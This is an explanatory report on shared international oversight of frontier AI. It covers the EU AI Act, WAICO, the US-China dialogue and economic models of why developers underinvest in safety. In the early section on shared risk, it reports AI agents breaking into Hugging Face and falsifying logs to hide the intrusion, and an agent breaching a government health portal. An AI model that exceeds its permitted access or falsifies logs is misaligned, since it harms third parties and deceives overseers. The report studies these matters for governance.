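# Shared international oversight of frontier AI and developers' own investment in safety

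## The shared risk and the bodies meant to oversee it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Their models write software, search the web and operate other programs, increasingly over long tasks with little human supervision. A dangerous flaw in one of these models can cause harm far from the company that trained it, so some researchers and officials have called for a shared oversight body. Several states or developers would give this body some power to inspect frontier AI work, set standards for it or halt it.

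*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) ties the word "frontier" to capability and deliberately sets no threshold of model size or computing power, since the boundary moves as the technology does. According to Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, the firms that build the models, make the chips and run the data centres are overwhelmingly in the United States and China. Those two governments could therefore regulate most frontier AI through domestic law, and an oversight body that neither joins would have to influence it indirectly.

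### Why each developer spends too little on safety

Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to make its systems less dangerous. The developer bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit, because an accident would also hurt people who have no stake in the company.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts two incidents from 2026 that illustrate the shared risk. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had any say in how much OpenAI spent on containing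 its agents. A bad enough accident at one company may also hurt rivals whose systems were untouched, by making customers distrust the whole industry and prompting new rules for everyone.

In a hypothetical example, an extra $10 million of testing would lower the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the developer $400 million, its competitors $1 billion in lost customers and blocked releases, and everybody else $3.6 billion. The testing would save the developer an expected $4 million, so a company that considers only its own finances would decline it. The expected saving for all developers together would be $14 million, so as a group they would gladly pay for the testing. For society as a whole, the saving would be $50 million. Economists call the part of the cost that falls on others an externality, and they usually predict that people will do too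 much of whatever causes it and too little to prevent it.

If the testing in the example cost $20 million, the developers as a group would also turn it down, and only an authority acting for the public would insist on it. A body that developers set up among themselves could therefore correct only part of the shortfall, even if it worked perfectly.

Competition widens the gap. When a developer delays a release for three more months of tests, it loses some sales to rivals, so the delay costs the company more than it costs the industry. According to Chatham House, companies also have commercial reasons to resist transparency requirements and verification, especially where the market rewards secrecy and speed.

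Developers earn the return on some safety spending themselves, because customers want models that follow instructions and do not delete their files. The argument that developers underinvest is strongest for harms that fall on outsiders, or that are so rare that no customer would notice the precaution. These include catastrophic harms, and there is good reason to think that developers left to themselves spend too little on preventing them. Any estimate of the shortfall is guesswork, however. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh judge that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks remain insufficiently understood.

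A government could correct the externality at home, by regulation or by making developers pay for the harm they cause. But governments face a version of the same problem. The state that hosts a developer gets the tax revenue, the jobs and whatever military advantage comes with the technology, while part of the harm falls on other countries. A national regulator that considers only harm within its own country will require less safety than countries would collectively want, and it will worry that strict rules let a rival country take the lead. These problems are the argument for an authority shared by several states.

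### What counts as a shared oversight body

A shared oversight body in its full form has three powers. It can inspect, obtaining documents and testing models even if the developer objects. It can set binding standards for what a developer must do or show before training or releasing a system. It can also stop a training run, block a release or take a system off the market. Real institutions hold these powers in part, or over only some companies, so whether one counts as a shared oversight body is a matter of degree. The powers also depend on one another. A body that can stop development but cannot inspect has to rely on what the developer chooses to tell it, and if nobody can check whether developers meet a standard, compliance is largely voluntary.

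Most proposals for international AI governance are for something other than shared oversight. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new institutions into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, coordination of policy, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. Only enforcement clearly fits the definition of shared oversight, though policy coordination can come close where the agreed rules are binding.

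A forum lets governments talk and agree on norms, but each government still makes its own decisions. A scientific panel assesses evidence; the best-known one, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, describes its work as "never policy-prescriptive". A joint laboratory pools money and researchers to do science or build systems, which may produce better safety methods but gives it no authority over outside companies. Some institutions combine functions, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites.

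The weaker forms still have value, and the literature review describes how a forum can help prepare for stricter regimes. But researchers on digital technologies often lack the kind of rich data, outside any company's control, that climate scientists have, as Bak-Coleman and others argue in a passage the review discusses. An AI panel with no right to inspect the systems would be at a disadvantage because it would have to base its consensus largely on what developers publish.

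### The bodies that exist in December 2026

Five arrangements come up most often when people ask who oversees frontier AI across borders.

| Body | Members | Power to inspect | Power to set standards | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Acts for the 27 EU states | Yes, including tests of the model | In part, within the AI Act | Yes, on the EU market |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU | None of its own | Shared testing methods, not binding | No |
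| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | None among its stated functions | Harmonises technical standards | None among its stated functions |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | No | Exchange of testing practices | No |

The European Commission comes closest to the definition. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it alone supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A regulator needs a fixed threshold to know which companies are accountable to it. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce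 the risks the tests reveal, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer. If these do not settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. Its own staff or independent experts can do this through the developer's programming interface or by examining the source code. Under Article 93 it can then tell the developer to meet its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to the model.

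Under Article 93, if a developer offers during talks with the Commission to take certain measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by decision. Oversight here builds on the developer's own promise instead of replacing it.

These powers apply only to the European market. The Act excludes military uses, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. A developer elsewhere can train a dangerous model and never offer it in Europe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an exercise, and a right to recall products affects that kind of activity only indirectly.

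The AI Act states developers' duties in broad terms, and a Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. Chatham House rightly calls the code highly contested and non-binding, but the duties themselves are binding, and a developer that ignores the code has to show by other means that it complies. The regulator's capacity may be the harder problem. According to Chatham House, the EU allocated €1 billion to enforcing and implementing the whole AI Act, while industry estimates put the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $527 billion for 2026 alone. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, since a regulator doesn't need to build data centres. But it does need people who understand the models as well as the developer's own staff do, and it has to hire them in the same market.

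The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has expertise but no legal powers. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. Its members are public institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the EU. China is not a member. The members compare testing methods and run joint tests, and any access to unreleased models comes through the individual institutes. Chatham House says regulators in general rely on developers' own reports or on voluntary access agreements. A developer can end access under a voluntary agreement by declining to renew it.

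The UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary report, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Governments discuss the report at the Global Dialogue. An English draft from the month before adoption, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both bodies to the non-military domain. Neither body can compel a developer to do anything, nor was either designed to.

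The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela signed, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. No G7 or EU member signed, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* reports. Frontier developers cluster in the United States and China, and WAICO includes only China.

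Its membership has since grown. In November a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that the organization had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify the agreement establishing it, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). It is less clear whether the organization legally exists yet. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement enters into force on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two dates. Delegates have met in Beijing for a first summit, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

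According to a summary published by the post-Soviet communications body RCC, WAICO's stated functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software. The Chinese spokesman stressed practical cooperation and capacity building for countries of the Global South. None of this involves entering a laboratory or stopping a release. The Business Times article argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without having authority. This seems plausible, because a country that gets its models and training through the organization will probably adopt its standards too. But influence over users in member countries would not by itself give WAICO control over the companies developing frontier AI.

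In late September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, leaders of the two countries that matter most, agreed on a dialogue about AI and a separate channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it also didn't specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would then disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Of the 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed, using public information up to August 2026, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near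 misses.

By 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced that the dialogue was under way. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not say how this would be checked, and he added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips.

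Inspection seems unlikely to grow out of this soon. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty because it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outsiders looking into confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. If that is right, the two governments are least willing to grant the power of inspection, on which the other two powers depend.

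No existing body can inspect and halt frontier work in both the United States and China, though there are many proposals for one and developers have made voluntary pledges. Whether creating one would help depends on three things. The first is substitution. Nobody can enforce a developer's promise to spend enough on safety, so the question is whether a body with the power to inspect and halt can achieve what that promise would have achieved. The second is delegation. A developer or state that hands decisions to such a body gives up control to a party that may know less than it does and want something different, so it needs a reason to prefer that to deciding for itself. The third is crowding out. A developer might spend less on finding flaws because it trusts the inspector to catch them before the public uses the model, or it might spend more because a flaw the inspector finds could block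 the release.

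## Why safety spending is hard to write into an agreement

An agreement that obliges a developer to invest in safety works only if someone can establish that the developer broke it. Economists who study contracts call an action observable if the other party can see it, and verifiable if a court or arbiter can establish it from evidence. An action is contractible if it is verifiable and the parties can also describe it in advance precisely enough to attach a penalty. *Incomplete Contracts and the Courts* sets out the field's standard assumption that both parties observe how some important matter turned out, but a court cannot verify it and so cannot enforce a contract that depends on it.

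For example, everyone on a developer's red team, the staff who attack a model to find its flaws, knows whether managers allowed enough time and access for a serious search. But the timesheets, test logs and signed report that reach a court may look much the same whether the search was serious or token. Going to court also costs money, and as Scott notes in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did.

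Some critics reject the assumption that people can know something and be unable to prove it. If both parties know the truth, a contract could ask each for a separate report and fine them when the reports differ, which gives each a reason to be honest if it expects the other to be honest. But the governments, rivals and members of the public who rely on a developer's promise don't know how hard it looked for flaws, and the people who do know mostly work for the developer. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* separates actions that others cannot observe from actions that nobody can describe and verify to a court, and safety investment often has both problems.

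### Four ways to count safety investment

An agreement could try to avoid this problem by naming a quantity that an auditor can count, such as the safety budget, the share of computing power used for safety, the number of safety staff or the months of delay before a release.

Suppose a developer promises to spend $200 million a year on safety. An accountant can confirm that the money left the safety account, but somebody has to decide which projects count as safety. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, helps both safety and sales. The developer can move an existing $150 million instruction-following team into its safety division, add $50 million of new work and keep its promise. Such relabelling isn't always dishonest, because a good deal of research serves both purposes. The developer can also charge its safety team more for computing than the computing costs. If a chip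 costs $1 an hour to run and the safety team is charged $3, $30 million of the safety budget buys only $10 million worth of computing.

Computing power looks harder to fake, since an inspector in a data centre could measure how many chips ran and for how long, but that wouldn't show what the work was for. One training run can teach a model both to reason better and to refuse dangerous requests, and there is no obvious way to divide the chip-hours between the two. A developer could also fill its safety quota with experiments on obsolete models.

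The amount a percentage represents also depends on the total it is taken from. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for a new system to monitor the company's models at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model to produce output). But the company did not say how much of its total computing power it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring would take the equivalent of 2% of OpenAI's computing power if the monitored work amounts to a tenth of the total, and 10% if it amounts to half.

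Counting safety staff requires deciding who does safety work. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former employee's estimate that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. A fall that large is informative, but the estimate depends on one person's view of who counted. Two years later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for the different risks all reported to the head of safety. The dispute seems to have been mainly about whether the people doing the work still formed a team.

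There may be good reasons for such an arrangement. In a note to employees that The Next Web quotes, an OpenAI executive called it "important that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development". Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may well achieve more than a separate department whose advice arrives too late. But an auditor then has to assess many engineers who each do some safety work, and an agreement that counted only full-time safety staff would discourage this integration.

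A promise to wait three months between finishing a model and releasing it is easier to check, because release dates are public. But the developer can still declare the model finished early, then use the three months to prepare the launch and train the successor. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, though it has acknowledged that this "did not halt all research". The company says it used the pause to harden and test its research systems, so the delay probably led to some real precautions, but the same two weeks could have passed without any. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a laboratory should get enough time to meet a safety bar instead of a fixed delay, according to The Next Web, but someone would then have to judge whether it had met the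 bar.

These numbers can still help identify obvious underinvestment. If a frontier developer reported two safety researchers and no testing period, the problem would be clear without an audit. The numbers are much less useful for telling adequate investment from investment that only looks adequate.

### How a target can reduce safety

A developer that meets a target by relabelling improves nothing, but a target can also make safety worse, for a reason that the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out in the context of employment. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* studies a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. One aim was to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even where good measures of output exist.

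Suppose a developer's safety staff have 100 hours a week to divide between running standard tests and searching for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. An auditor can count only the tests. The two tasks are equally tiring, and the staff begin with 50 hours on each. An agreement then rewards them for every test they complete. Moving an hour from searching to testing takes no extra effort and earns more reward, so they keep moving hours until they have stopped searching. If safety requires both tasks, and its value is the product of the hours spent on each, that value falls from 50 × 50 = 2,500 to 100 × 0 = 0. It would still be zero if the reward led the staff to work 120 hours, all of them on tests.

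The effect is usually less extreme. In a simple version of the model, the employer has an exact measure of one task and no measure of the other. The best reward for an extra hour of measured work is then

α = B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ is the benefit of an extra hour of measured work, B₂ is the benefit of an extra hour of unmeasured work, and k is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If an hour of testing is worth $300, an hour of searching is worth $500 and each extra hour of testing displaces half an hour of searching, the best reward is $300 − $250 = $50. If it displaces 0.6 hours, the best reward is zero, and the employer should pay a flat wage even though it can measure testing perfectly.

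The argument depends on k, the extent to which measured safety work displaces unmeasured work. Some measured work helps unmeasured work, as when software written for routine tests also speeds up the search for new failures. In that case k is negative and a strong reward for testing makes sense. Nobody has a good estimate of k for frontier AI, but both kinds of work use the same small group of researchers and the same chips, so some displacement seems likely.

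A developer also differs from an employee on a flat wage because the market already rewards it heavily for capable models, so its unmeasured safety work competes with product development even without an agreement. In the multitask model, an employer can encourage unmeasured work by weakening the reward for competing work. For AI, that would mean making it less profitable to release a flawed model, which doesn't require counting hours of safety research.

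### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Probably the best-known attempt to put a number on safety investment is a promise OpenAI made on 5 July 2023, when it was setting up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to aligning such systems, which means getting them to follow human intent. The company described the team as its chief bet in basic research on the problem and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

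The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and it gave no timetable within the four years. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), citing a person familiar with the team's work, that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the final year. If a company's computing power started at 100 units and doubled every year, 20 units a year would be 20% of the total in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth, while 5 units a year would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

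About six people familiar with the team told Kahn it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed its allocations every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. The sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

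In July 2024 five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing power went to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then wrote in a post, which NDTV reproduced, that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company".

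In 2023, the stated purpose of OpenAI's promise was to align superintelligent systems. By 2024 it was safety in general, which can include making today's chatbots less likely to give harmful answers. The original announcement described such work as in addition to the new team's. OpenAI may have meant safety in general all along, and the announcement did mention other teams, but that reading makes the promise much easier to keep.

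An arbiter deciding whether OpenAI kept its word would need to know how much computing power the company had secured by July 2023, how much each project had used since, and which projects counted. OpenAI could supply the figures and usage records under a court order, but there was no agreed rule about which projects counted. The four years also run until July 2027, so the company can still say that most of the computing is to come. And a public announcement isn't a contract with anyone, so it's unclear who could sue. Kahn's interviews make it very likely that the Superalignment team got much less than it expected, but they don't establish that OpenAI broke the promise as written.

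Some of this was bad drafting. OpenAI could have promised a number of chip-hours for each year and named an auditor to check them, and outsiders would then know much more. If enforceable, such a promise would also have protected the team when managers wanted the chips for something else. But it would still have needed a definition of alignment research, and OpenAI's own researchers would have been best able to judge whether a project met it.

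### Governing results instead of spending

An agreement could leave out spending and instead set a ceiling on the risk that a system poses, letting the developer decide how much to spend on staying below it. This is a serious objection to the argument so far, because relabelling research would not help a developer whose system exceeded the ceiling.

One instrument for this is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy and petrochemicals, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question fixed design rules. The developer writes the case, and somebody else reviews it, assuming the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Showing that the developer used the best available tests isn't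 enough. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example that defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

Nobody could confirm such a figure just by watching for disasters. An observer would need about 30 million years of disaster-free operation to be 95% confident, from that record alone, that the risk was below one in 10 million per year. A hundred models running for ten years each would provide only 1,000 years. Even if the true risk were a thousand times the ceiling, those models would still have about a 90% chance of causing no disaster in that time. The reviewer therefore has to rely on the developer's tests and reasoning, and how far to trust them depends partly on how hard the developer looked for problems. According to Buhl and colleagues, practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is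 little empirical evidence that they work, and critics say they can give a false sense of assurance.

Courts can also govern results by making developers pay for harm after it happens. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives even voluntary standards some legal force in the United States, because courts there judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, whatever the industry's custom. It cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though many tugboats had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. After an accident, a court would find it much harder to establish whether a laboratory had searched thoroughly enough for flaws than whether a boat had a radio. The paper also points out that catastrophic harm could exceed an industry's ability to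 compensate the victims. The threat of damages loses force once they exceed what a company can pay, so liability is a better answer to moderate harms than to the disasters that most worry supporters of shared oversight.

Evaluations before release don't require waiting for an accident, but the developer knows more about them than the reviewer does. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one version of a test. A developer that tries five independent versions and submits only the best result has about a 67% chance of submitting a pass. A reviewer can prevent this by choosing the test or by making the developer register it beforehand. That takes expertise and access to information, and Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators have limited amounts of both.

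Outsiders can run public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but a better score may not reflect more investment in safety. In *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks track general capability, so more capable models tend to get better safety scores. A developer could meet a target on such a benchmark by training the more powerful model it already planned to train, without investing anything extra in safety. The improvement may still be real, since a more capable model may well make fewer false statements.

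The finding is less of a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model passes a test by being unable to help build a weapon, the test gets harder to pass as models become more capable. But the result depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out what the model can do, and a developer that wants to release the model has a reason not to try very hard. An agreement about results therefore still depends on effort that can't be verified.

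Results-based agreements therefore make most sense where harm is frequent enough to measure or where a reviewer can run good tests independently. Elsewhere they leave a lot to judgment. Schuett and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in regulation, where specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than broad principles but go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mainly with principles and supervising developers closely, partly because they think regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Buhl and colleagues likewise warn that highly specific commitments may not suit future systems, because people understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing fast. If they are right, the parties can agree in advance that a system must be "safe enough", but they will have to leave much of what that requires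 undecided until somebody can examine the system.

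## What an enforceable prior commitment would achieve

If an arbiter could establish how much safety work a developer had done, developers could make binding promises about that work. A shared oversight body would have to achieve roughly what those promises would in order to replace them.

A prior commitment is a promise that a developer makes before it decides what to train, how fast to go and how much to test. It is enforceable if the expected penalty for breaking it is greater than the gain. Suppose skipping tests would save a developer $30 million and an arbiter catches one breach in four. A $100 million fine then has an expected cost of only $25 million, so the developer skips the tests. A $130 million fine would deter it, because the expected cost rises to $32.5 million.

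A pledge such as OpenAI's 20 percent promise is also made before the decisions, but a developer that breaks it loses at most some reputation. An enforceable commitment settles the requirements in advance, whereas a regulator with continuing powers can set them after seeing the system.

Liability leaves the developer free to choose but makes it pay if harm follows, and the prospect of paying can change what it does beforehand. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability deters unsafe releases even when the worst outcome is existential, because the same failure of control could cause either a limited accident or a catastrophe. A developer that takes care to avoid paying for an accident also makes a catastrophe less likely. This partly answers the problem that no company could pay for a catastrophe. But a developer that thinks it will probably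 get away with an unsafe release can still take the gamble, while an enforceable promise would rule out the release.

### The benchmark: everyone binds at once

In the hypothetical example from the first section, $10 million of testing would save the developer an expected $4 million and its competitors $10 million. Suppose there are six identical developers, so that an accident at one costs each of the other five $200 million. Acting alone, none of them pays for the testing. If all six bind themselves to it, each pays $10 million and saves an expected $14 million, for an expected net gain of $4 million. Of the $14 million, $4 million comes from the developer's own tests and $2 million from each rival's.

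Each developer would do even better by skipping its own tests while the others kept their promise, since it would save $10 million and lose only $4 million. Developers are therefore likely to break an unenforced promise, but an expected penalty of more than $6 million would make breaking it unprofitable.

This benchmark shows what developers would choose if each could bind itself on condition that the others did too. They would still ignore the harm to everybody else.

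The example leaves out the advantage of being first, which is the main reason to expect developers to cut corners on safety. Several economic models include this advantage.

### Racing for a prize

The simplest model is in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level; otherwise, it causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing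 to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium: no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether.

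Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements to leave this equilibrium only in passing, but their assumptions show what one would be worth. If both teams bound themselves to complete safety, their scores would fall by the same amount, so each would still win half the time. There would be no disasters, and each team's expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. A penalty would still be necessary, because a team whose rival kept its promise could raise its own payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its safety level to about 0.82.

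In the model's two-team example, the risk rises from one half to two thirds when both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, because teams that know they are nearly level cut precautions to get ahead. An oversight body with no power except to publish each developer's progress could therefore make such a race more dangerous.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that split scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would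 hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments". According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. So a company might gain from binding itself even if no other company did. By the same logic, companies have a selfish reason to support industry-wide rules, since a common rule reduces the pressure to match a reckless rival.

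### When developers might pace themselves

Companies that can watch and respond to each other may not need an enforceable promise. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leading company's technology stays within what society can handle, but beyond that point a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Each company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

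Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the safe limit does. Whether two companies that start at the limit will pace depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster would occur if both raced from there.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is not an equilibrium and the companies race.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
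- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

The lower threshold is the extra profit growth that each company gets when both race instead of pacing. The upper one is the extra growth a company gets from racing when its rival will race anyway. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

When the hazard is below 0.5, the companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they wouldn't want a binding promise to pace. Between 0.5 and 1, both would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. An enforceable promise would be most useful in this range, because each company could then count on the other to pace. When the hazard is above 1, companies that start level at the safe limit can pace without a promise, but if the technology is already far beyond that limit, the leader may still prefer to race.

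In the middle range, the companies can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. The threat works only if each quickly sees what the other is doing, but developers often have internal models that outsiders know nothing about. If a company can hide its progress for six months and g is 0.5, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough, and that the limit depends on the danger. With the numbers above, a constant hazard and the discount rate from the paper's illustrations, companies can tolerate a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

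A companion paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models companies that can stop but cannot restart. Each would like both to stop, but neither wants to go first. If each company would learn slowly enough that its rival had stopped, one equilibrium is for both to continue until a disaster occurs. This is the only equilibrium if each company's trust that its rival is rational is low enough. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who said he would prefer a joint slowdown but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

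These results suggest a more modest commitment, in which developers promise to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. An evaluator can probably verify what a model can do more easily than how hard its developers searched for flaws, although a developer could still hide a model from the evaluator. This commitment conflicts less than it seems to with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. Their teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so they can use knowledge of a rival's position only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can use the same knowledge to punish a rival for speeding up.

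### Binding safety and binding speed

So far, a promise about safety has more or less also been a promise to move more slowly, because precautions slow a developer down. But a developer could spend more on safety and still work as fast as it can on the next model.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) compares the two kinds of promise in a numerical model of three developers. They start when AI automates machine-learning engineering and finish when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage, so a slower developer reaches each stage knowing more. A catastrophe at one developer wipes out what all three stand to earn.

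A developer should accept another month of delay if the month reduces the danger by enough. For the industry acting together, "enough" is the monthly discount rate r, since one of the developers will win the prize whatever the common pace. A developer choosing alone demands a reduction of

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn. The first term is N times the discount rate because the developer bears only one Nth of the danger it adds. The second comes from the contest. With r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5%, π at one half and three developers, the total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times what the industry would demand.

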